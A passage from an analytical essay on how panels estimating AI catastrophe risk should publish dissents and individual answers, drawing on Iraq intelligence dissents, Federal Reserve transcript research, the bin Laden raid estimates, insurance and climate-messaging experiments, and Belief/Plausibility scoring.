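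Names were useful in 2002 because they showed that the doubts about Iraq's aluminum tubes came from the Energy Department's technical experts. They would be less useful on a panel of 40 academics whom few readers have heard of. If the panel fears that members won't sign their dissents, it could publish their reasons with a description such as "a member who works on AI testing" and say how many other members agree.

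### Do dissents help people who want to mislead?

One objection to publishing dissents is that interested parties will exploit them. A company that opposes regulation could quote the one panel member who sees no danger and claim that the science is unsettled, and a campaign group could do the same with the one member who expects disaster. Experiments could test whether readers give a lone dissenter too much weight, but the panel can at least make such misuse harder by reporting how many members held each view.

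Politicians fought over the Iraq intelligence once it was public. In 2008, when a Senate committee compared officials' prewar statements with the evidence, four Republicans signed a conclusion accusing Democrats of having "cherry-picked information" (Los Angeles Times, *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*). The committee's 2004 report had also carried a dissent by Democrats, who accused the administration of politicising the work of intelligence analysts (Los Angeles Times, *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*). Both statements followed party lines, and readers could take that into account because they knew who had signed them.

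Secrecy also let officials choose which parts of the estimate to make public. While it was classified, they could quote the majority's view and leave out the dissents, and few people were in a position to correct them. Hiding the dissents helped the side that wanted to exaggerate the agencies' certainty. National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006) describes an allegation that President Bush authorised an aide to share parts of the estimate with a reporter ten days before its official release.

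Supporters of disclosure also argue that suppressed dissents come out anyway and then do more damage to the group's credibility. The bureau's dissent did come out, but about nine months after the white paper and four months after the invasion, when it could help an inquiry but was too late to inform the decision. That release was partial, and when the CIA answered a request for the full estimate in June 2004, only 14 of the 93 pages it sent contained any text, according to the National Security Archive (2004).

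The argument also relies on a biased sample, since nobody can count the suppressed dissents that never became public. The State Department's dissent could be released in 2003 because its analysts had written it into the estimate the year before. If a member of the UN panel objected to a finding only in a meeting, there may be no document to release.

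## Federal Reserve transcripts: how being on the record changes what experts say

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a record even of objections that people raised only in a meeting. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates and has 19 members when full: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one time. Staff began taping the meetings in the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were wiped afterwards.

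In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) learned that staff had kept typed transcripts of its taped meetings. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, as Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) recount in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. Members could expect the same for future meetings, though the Fed made this formal only in February 1995. The change surprised most members, and the committee didn't choose it to improve its debates, so researchers can compare what the same people said before and after they knew they were on the record.

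Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had opposed publication. He told Congress that members would stop raising half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". According to the economics site VoxEU, James Madison likewise thought that the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 had succeeded because it met in secret.

### Disagreement in the room and in the vote

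For *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposals. Members without a vote objected to his proposed interest rate 19.3 percent of the time, and members with a vote objected 11.8 percent of the time. Voters objected to his proposed "bias", a signal about where rates might go next, 19.1 percent of the time. But only 7.5 percent of the official votes, which covered both the rate and the bias, were dissents. At these rates, voters would have objected aloud to the bias alone about 120 times and cast about 55 dissenting votes, so more than half of the voters who objected aloud must have then voted with Greenspan.

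Meade suggests several reasons why members who disagree may not dissent. They may dissent only when the difference is large, or may fear that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed. They may also want to support a chair who has to defend the decision in Congress, or speak up mainly to influence the next meeting. A group with few named dissents may therefore still disagree a good deal.

Meade's original figures were much higher, at 34 percent for non-voters and 28 percent for voters. The economists Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni pointed out the error, and she published a correction. The abstract of *The FOMC* still gives a rate of about 30 percent, while the corrected figures give a combined rate of about 15 percent for voters and non-voters.

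Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether publication itself discouraged members from objecting. They found that members voiced less dissent after 1993, and the 2004 version of the paper reports this for both the interest rate and the bias. But they compared the committee's average behaviour before and after the change, so some of the drop could have come from economic conditions that left members with less to argue about.

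### Better preparation and less argument

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of publishing the transcripts from everything else that changed. They expected publication to matter most to members with little experience at the Fed, because outsiders know less about them and each remark can do more to help or harm their reputations. Comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession.

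The main comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and the 19 people who were on the committee in October 1993. It treats two parts of each meeting separately. Members first described the state of the economy, after weeks of preparation. They then discussed what to do about interest rates, and had to react on the spot because Greenspan opened this part with his own proposal.

The researchers counted words, questions and numbers. They also used an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. They used Meade's record of who had objected to work out which topics members talked about when they disagreed with Greenspan. They could then use anyone's mix of topics to estimate the probability that the person was agreeing with him.

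| | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| *Discussion of the economy* | | |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% |
| *Discussion of interest rates* | | |
| Words spoken | +30% | +17% (not significant) |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

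(The last column compares a newcomer with a colleague who has 20 more years at the Fed. All changes are percentages of the average before publication.)

Newcomers seem to have prepared more. They quoted more figures, and when describing the economy they raised topics that their colleagues didn't. In the second discussion they became more cautious. They asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

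Publication cut a newcomer's probability of disagreeing, relative to a veteran's, by about 3 percentage points. Disagreement was already rare, with an average probability of about 14 percent before 1993, so this drop was roughly a fifth of that average.

This is also one of the less secure results. It loses statistical significance if the algorithm sorts the words into 70 topics instead of 40. When Hansen and colleagues replaced their estimate with Meade and Stasavage's own record of who objected, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but could have been chance. The two papers agree that publication discouraged some dissent. Meade and Stasavage find a decline in dissent across the committee, but Hansen and colleagues did not find that the committee as a whole became more likely to agree with Greenspan.

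The evidence for better preparation also has a weakness. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when there was no change. Newcomers' use of numbers in the first discussion appeared to rise by 47.5 percent, almost as much as after the real change. That estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and the researchers attributed it to noise. Their other measure of preparation, time spent on topics involving data, supports this explanation because it rose after the real change and fell after the invented one.

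To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method similar to the one Google developed to rank web pages. Members score highly if other influential members later discuss the topics they raised. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

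That conclusion depends on what the influence score measures. A newcomer who had become good at guessing what Greenspan would discuss next would also score well, even without telling him anything new. The researchers say the finding doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved.

The committee could also have moved its real debate into unrecorded conversations. One former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors in their offices before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. He had fewer chances to do this with the regional presidents, who work in other cities. The main results get stronger when the analysis leaves out the governors, so private talks with them probably don't explain the findings.

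Hansen and colleagues think committees can keep most of the benefits of being on the record and avoid much of the drawbacks. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank decided to publish transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. An expert panel could similarly keep its discussion private and publish each member's final answer and reasons.

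### Why a reputation can push a forecast either way

Conformity is one distortion that a public reputation can cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks a recession is 60 percent likely, but everyone else predicts growth. If she predicts a recession, she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that she alone will be wrong and look foolish. If she mainly fears embarrassment, she will predict growth instead, because if she is wrong, everyone else will be too.

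Suppose that 19 forecasters predict growth and the twentieth agrees that a recession is only 20 percent likely. If he joins them, he has an 80 percent chance of being right but shares the credit with 19 others, so he can expect 4 percent of it. If he predicts a recession, he has a 20 percent chance of getting all of it. So a forecaster who mainly wants attention will predict a recession even though he thinks growth is more likely.

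In economic theory, people who are unsure of their own ability tend to herd, while those who are confident in it have more reason to exaggerate. Hansen and colleagues cite a study by Hong, Kubik and Solomon of stock analysts, who publish company earnings forecasts under their own names. Analysts with less than three years' experience stayed closer to the consensus than more experienced ones. Because herding narrows the spread of named forecasts and exaggeration widens it, readers can't tell from the spread alone how much forecasters really disagree.

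Giving each expert a lasting identification number can reduce both problems. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists about growth, inflation and unemployment, publishes each respondent's forecasts under such a number instead of a name. Readers can check whether a forecaster has been too optimistic over ten years, but the forecaster gets no public credit or blame. This removes much of the incentive to herd or stand out, but also some of the incentive to prepare.

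Identifying forecasters by number instead of name has limits. If a bank publishes its own forecasts that match forecaster 40's to the decimal, readers can guess who forecaster 40 is. If a forecaster changes jobs and a successor takes over the number, the record mixes two people's judgment.

### The dot plot and the missing dot

The Fed publishes less about its own members' forecasts. Every quarter, members state where they expect interest rates to go, and the "dot plot" shows each answer as a dot without a name or identifying number. Readers can see the spread but can't track any one member's forecasts from one quarter to the next.

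The Federal Reserve's dot plot of 17 June 2026 had only 18 dots. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, the new chair, had not submitted a projection. He has long objected to guidance about future rates because he thinks it constrains the committee, according to Republic World's *Five Key Takeaway's From Kevin Warsh's First Federal Reserve Meet*. He encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs.

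Nine of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts expected steady rates or one cut in 2026, and nine expected at least one increase. Republic World gives the median as an increase of a quarter of a percentage point, which doesn't show that the officials were evenly split. A forecast from Warsh would have decided which side the median fell on. The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go* reports that he was still not submitting forecasts when he later announced changes to the committee's meetings for 2027, though the quarterly projections continued.

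### How far this carries to AI experts

Applying these results to people who estimate AI risk means reasoning by analogy, and the two settings differ in important ways.

Newcomers at the Fed were conforming to a specific proposal from a powerful person, the chair. *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) finds that the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one for one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have little effect. Experts who give their first estimates privately have no such person to agree with, but they may know the median from an earlier survey. If their names will appear beside their answers, they have a reason to stay near it.

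Pressure from employers is probably stronger in AI than at the Fed. Hansen and colleagues suggest that regional presidents reacted more than governors to being on the record because they also answer to their own banks' boards. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a family to feed tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors. An AI company employee who publicly gives a high probability of catastrophe may have more to lose than a Fed president, whose words stay private for five years.

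Reputation may also affect AI experts differently. Newcomers at the Fed wanted to look competent, but some AI experts are known for a particular view. A researcher famous for putting the risk at 50 percent who now privately thinks it is 20 percent could lose allies and invitations by signing the new figure. This would push her to repeat her old estimate, an effect the Fed studies didn't measure. Named AI forecasters sometimes change their estimates in public, but readers can't know how often others have changed their minds without saying so.

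The benefit of better preparation may be smaller too, because nobody will soon find out who was right. In a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, which Hansen and colleagues use, the career incentive to work hard is

Σ β^*s* × *h*/(*k* + *s* × *h*)

where *s* counts future periods, β is how much a person values each period relative to the one before, *k* is how much outsiders already know about the person's ability, and *h* is how much they learn from each period's results. If β is 0.9 and *h* and *k* are both 1, the sum is about 1.56. If results reveal only a hundredth as much, it falls to about 0.08. A probability of catastrophe by 2100 reveals almost nothing about its author's skill for decades. Names should therefore do more to improve forecasts that will soon be tested, and written reasons that other experts can judge now, than the catastrophe estimate itself.

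Apart from any effect on what members say, naming the speakers in Fed transcripts helps researchers study why members disagree. The economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko describes an analysis of the transcripts which found that members disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about how interest rates affect the economy, and less because they read the data differently. Researchers could do the same for AI experts if they had each person's reasons over several years, though identifying each expert by the same code every year would work as well as using names.

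An experiment could test whether AI experts answer differently when named. A survey could recruit only experts who are willing to sign their answers, then tell a random half of them, before they answer, that their names will be withheld. Any systematic difference between the halves would come from being named. Comparing experts who sign with those who don't would not isolate that effect, because the two groups may already hold different views. With just under 400 people in each half, the survey would probably detect a change from 51 to 41 percent in the share who put the risk at 10 percent or more. The organisers could then ask experts who had refused to sign the same questions anonymously, to see whose views a named survey leaves out.

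## What readers and decision-makers do with one number or several

In spring 2011, US intelligence analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama had to decide whether to order a raid, and his advisers gave him their separate probabilities in person. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports these figures from a book by the journalist Mark Bowden. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95 percent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60 percent. Most estimates seemed to be about 80 percent, but some were as low as 40 or 30 percent.

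Obama reportedly complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser write that he settled on odds of about 50/50. According to WUSF (2014), he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television a week after the raid and added that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that Obama ever put the odds at 50/50. If Obama only meant that nobody knew, his figure wasn't an estimate that can be compared with those of his advisers.

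### The case for giving the president one figure

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the advisers should have combined their estimates before the president saw them. They compare his position to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. One urn has 40 percent red marbles and the other 80 percent, so the chance of drawing red is 60 percent. Anyone who acts as if the chance were lower is giving more weight to the 40 percent urn without reason.

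The mean of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is 69 percent, the median is 70, and the geometric mean of odds gives 75. All three are well above 50 percent, and the choice of pooling rule matters far less here than for a panel whose answers run from 0.1 to 90 percent.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the lowest of the four figures less weight because it came from a "Red Team", a group of analysts told to challenge the evidence. Leaving it out raises the mean to 78 percent. They suggest that a "synthesizer" on the staff should judge how credible each estimate is, because the analysts know one another's work better than the president does. But the president can check that person's judgment only if given the weights and the original estimates along with the combined figure.

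Averaging also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40. Their mean is 35 percent, but if the two clues are independent signs of war, someone who knew both should be at about 84 percent. Whoever combines the estimates needs the analysts' reasons as well as their numbers to work this out. This was less of a problem at Abbottabad because, as Morell recalled, everyone was looking at the same intelligence.

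### Whether to act now or wait

A single probability doesn't tell a president whether to wait for more evidence, and neither does a range. Advisers can disagree widely after every source has run dry, or agree closely the day before decisive news arrives. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to report an estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move within a set time. They give three hypothetical forecasts, each of which starts at 70 percent. The last column below assumes a president who would order the raid at any probability above 55 percent:

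| Where the estimate may be in a month | Chance that the news would stop the raid |
|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80%, all equally likely | 0% |
| 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) | 25% |
| 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) | 15% |

In the first case, this president gains nothing by waiting. The news is most likely to stop the raid in the second case, but it is worth more in the third because there it would always stop a raid on a compound where bin Laden certainly wasn't. In the second case, it would usually stop a raid that still had an even chance of finding him. The cruxes that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants looked for serve a similar purpose for AI risk by identifying news that could change an estimate.

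Separate numbers can also show whether the disagreement affects the decision. Keith's approach of working through a choice once per expert would reveal this. If the raid were worth ordering at any probability above 25 percent, every adviser's estimate would support it. If the threshold were 70 percent, the mean of 69 would narrowly count against the raid, although most of the advisers were at about 80. The president would then have to decide whose judgment to trust, but would not know this if given only the mean.

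The raid succeeded, but Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a good outcome doesn't prove the process was sound. Obama apparently never got a combined figure, so the episode also doesn't show that a range confuses people who get both.

### Insurers with vague or conflicting advice

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked 80 actuaries, underwriters and managers at US insurance companies to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Each claim would cost $100,000, and two risk-modelling firms estimated its annual probability. In one version, both firms estimated 1 percent. In another, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent. In the third, one firm estimated 0.5 percent and the other 2 percent. Each participant priced all three hazards, with a different version for each.

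For a one-year contract, average premiums were 25 percent higher when the firms agreed on a range than when they agreed on 1 percent, and 30 percent higher when the firms conflicted. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers are averse to uncertain probabilities. But an insurer who averaged the firms' figures of 0.5 and 2 percent would get 1.25 percent, which raises the expected claims from $1,000 to $1,250. That insurer might therefore charge about 25 percent more without any aversion to uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they put the expected claims at $1,125, which removes only half of the difference. Median premiums rose by between 50 and 92.5 percent, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

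Premiums were similar whether experts disagreed or agreed on a range. Across the three hazards, one-year premiums were 4.5 percent higher when experts disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For fire, they were 8.3 percent lower, which was only just statistically significant.

Conflict did more damage to the insurers' opinion of the firms. In the fire scenario, 58 percent of insurers agreed that both firms had done their work very well when the firms gave the same probability, but only 20 percent did when the firms gave different ones. For floods and hurricanes, the differences were too small to rule out chance. Cabantous and colleagues had expected conflict to reduce trust because Michael Smithson had earlier found that people prefer advisers who agree on a vague answer to advisers who give precise but conflicting ones. Smithson attributed this preference to a mental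 shortcut that makes conflicting advisers seem less credible.

This suggests that publishing a panel's individual answers may lower readers' trust in the experts even if it hardly changes what readers do. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since two firms that estimate 0.5 and 2 percent can't both be right, though both can be competent when the data are poor.

### What messages about scientific agreement change

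Experiments on climate change have measured how the public responds to expert agreement and disagreement. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people recruited online. About a third read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Another third read this and that 88 percent agree that climate change is a crisis. The rest read an unrelated control message.

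The table compares the first message with the control. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The last column translates it on the assumption that the answers follow a bell curve, so that an effect of zero would give 50 percent:

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Share of message readers above the control average |
|---|---|---|
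| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

Participants learned the fact they read but changed their own views only slightly, and there was weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action. The participants were not typical of their countries, as 68 percent had a university degree. Before reading it, they had estimated the agreement at about 85 percent on average, so their estimates had little room to change.

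Adding the 88 percent figure did not further change participants' beliefs, worry or support. The researchers suggest that 88 percent agreement may not be high enough to convince people. But participants had already guessed about 84 percent, so they learned little from the message.

Visible dissent may have more effect on policy support. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment that varied scientists' apparent certainty and found that even modest dissent lowered support. This is consistent with the 27-country result, because people who already assume that scientists agree learn little from a consensus message, but evidence of dissent may surprise them.

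Political attitudes can also limit these effects. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, a US survey experiment, found that party identity and especially the politicisation of the science weakened the influence of consensus statements. But in the 27-country test, people on the political right raised their estimates of scientific agreement slightly more than others, probably because their initial estimates were lower.

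Policy support is a poor measure of whether a message informs people. A false claim that all experts expect an AI catastrophe might well raise support for regulation, and an accurate account of their disagreement might lower it. Someone comparing ways to report a panel's estimates should first test whether readers can say roughly how many experts gave high and low answers.

The climate message also differs from a panel number because it reports how many scientists accept one claim, and nearly all of them do. Landrum and Slater discuss the objection that even such a percentage plays down how scientists reach a consensus. There is no comparable agreement on AI risk. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers split almost evenly over whether the chance of extinction or disempowerment was at least 10 percent. A message reporting that split would show people that experts disagree, so its effects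 might be closer to those Aklin and Urpelainen found.

None of these experiments showed people estimates of AI risk. A direct test could give one group a panel's median, another the median and quartiles, and a third every panelist's answer. If the format changed readers' understanding as much as the climate message did, about 70 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting an effect as small as the one on worry would take about 6,300 per group.

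### One estimate, or one for each school of thought

In a chapter for the OECD, Baret, Révai and colleagues argue that a single estimate is more useful to decision-makers than many separate judgments. They would allow two or three estimates where experts belong to distinct schools of thought.

Baret and colleagues asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people, such as the PISA tests for school pupils. They wanted a consensus partly because what current AI can do should be knowable, though they still consider it vital to tell policymakers about any real dispute. Their argument for consensus is weaker for a catastrophe by 2100, because no expert can look up or test the answer.

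The project also shows how an average can go out of date before anyone publishes it. After a survey, the experts met online and could then revise their ratings. They often said in the meetings how they would change their answers but didn't update the survey, so the team had to supplement the survey results with the experts' comments.

Publishing one estimate per school of thought works only if the organiser can identify the schools without looking at the estimates. Suppose the organiser takes the ten experts who gave answers from 0.1 to 90 percent and calls the lower five "sceptics" and the upper five "concerned". The medians of the two groups are 0.5 and 20 percent, which are the quartiles of the whole panel. An organiser could split any panel this way, even one whose experts don't belong to distinct schools.

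Experts who share a job title don't necessarily share a view of AI risk. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, for example, disagreed widely. Grouping experts by their reasons might work better than grouping them by job title. One estimate could come from those who think AI systems will resist human control by default, and another from those who don't. Readers would then know which claim to judge when choosing between the estimates.

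### Belief and Plausibility instead of one probability

Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would ask each expert for more than a probability (*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, 2026). He argues that a probability mixes uncertainty from randomness with uncertainty from ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger problem in AI risk.

He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. In his terms, the Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

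For AI risk, an expert would divide 100 percent between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert who claims to know the odds, and assigns 25 percent to *C* and 75 percent to *N*, gives a probability of 25 percent. An expert who admits to knowing almost nothing, and assigns 0.1 percent to *C*, 0.3 percent to *N* and 99.6 percent to *I*, gives the same probability.

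The second expert's 25 percent depends on Lohn's formula, which divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence. Dividing it equally between the two outcomes would give 49.9 percent. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends mostly on the choice of formula.

Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers could show whether two experts disagree about the danger itself or about how much anyone knows.

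An estimate based on little knowledge won't necessarily change soon. If someone can pick up the die and look at the hidden sides, their probability of a star could soon move to anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. If the die is glued to the table, they know just as little, but their probability will stay the same. A policymaker deciding whether to wait also needs to ask whether the estimate is likely to change in the meantime.

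Combining several experts' answers is harder. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. The table includes his results from two standard rules, Dempster's and Yager's. The last row uses logarithmic pooling, which he recommends when experts have seen the same evidence. If the experts express no ignorance, this method gives the same result as the geometric mean of odds.

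| What the remaining 85 and 80% represent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's rule gives a result below both experts' figures because it treats the experts as independent witnesses who each consider a catastrophe unlikely. Experts who have read the same papers are not independent, so the rule would count the same evidence twice. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce varied and even strange results, and that experts have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities.

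The terms "Belief" and "Plausibility" could easily mislead the public. An expert who knows nothing has a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of 100 percent, and a news story might report only the 100 percent. Lohn expects that some Plausibility figures will be alarmingly high and could motivate more aggressive policy. The answers to his extra questions would be most useful if they were reported separately for each expert before anyone combines them.

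### A headline figure with the answers behind it

An organiser can publish one figure, the spread and the individual answers together. For the panel of ten, the headline could read, "The median estimate is 3.5 percent, the middle half of answers runs from 0.5 to 20 percent, and one expert says 90." A data file would hold each expert's answers and reasons under a consistent label, along with the exact questions and the pooling rule.

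Friedman and Zeckhauser would leave out the range and report one probability and one statement of responsiveness. They argue that a range with no further information is equivalent to its midpoint. The midpoint of 0.5 and 20 percent is about 10 percent, almost three times the panel's median, so a range on its own could badly mislead readers about a small risk. Printing the median beside the range avoids this problem. They similarly warn that if "remote" covers 0 to 10 percent, a reader may take it to mean 5 percent when the analyst had one in a million in mind.

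The range also has to show how far the experts disagree. The interval beside the MIT panel's mean did not show this. The ice-sheet study by Bamber and colleagues came closer to a layered report, because readers could go from its headline estimate to each numbered expert's results.

The main weakness of layered reporting is that most people see only the top layer, as happened with the MIT panel's one-in-five figure. Organisers can't control what others copy, but they can put the spread in the same sentence as the headline figure, so that a journalist would have to cut it deliberately rather than miss it in a data file.

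Publishing in layers also doesn't remove the risk that colleagues will recognise an expert on a small panel. To reduce it, the organiser could remove identifying details from the experts' reasons, or release the labelled answers only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. The public would still get the median, the quartiles and the highest and lowest answers, which a panel can publish without linking any two answers to the same person.
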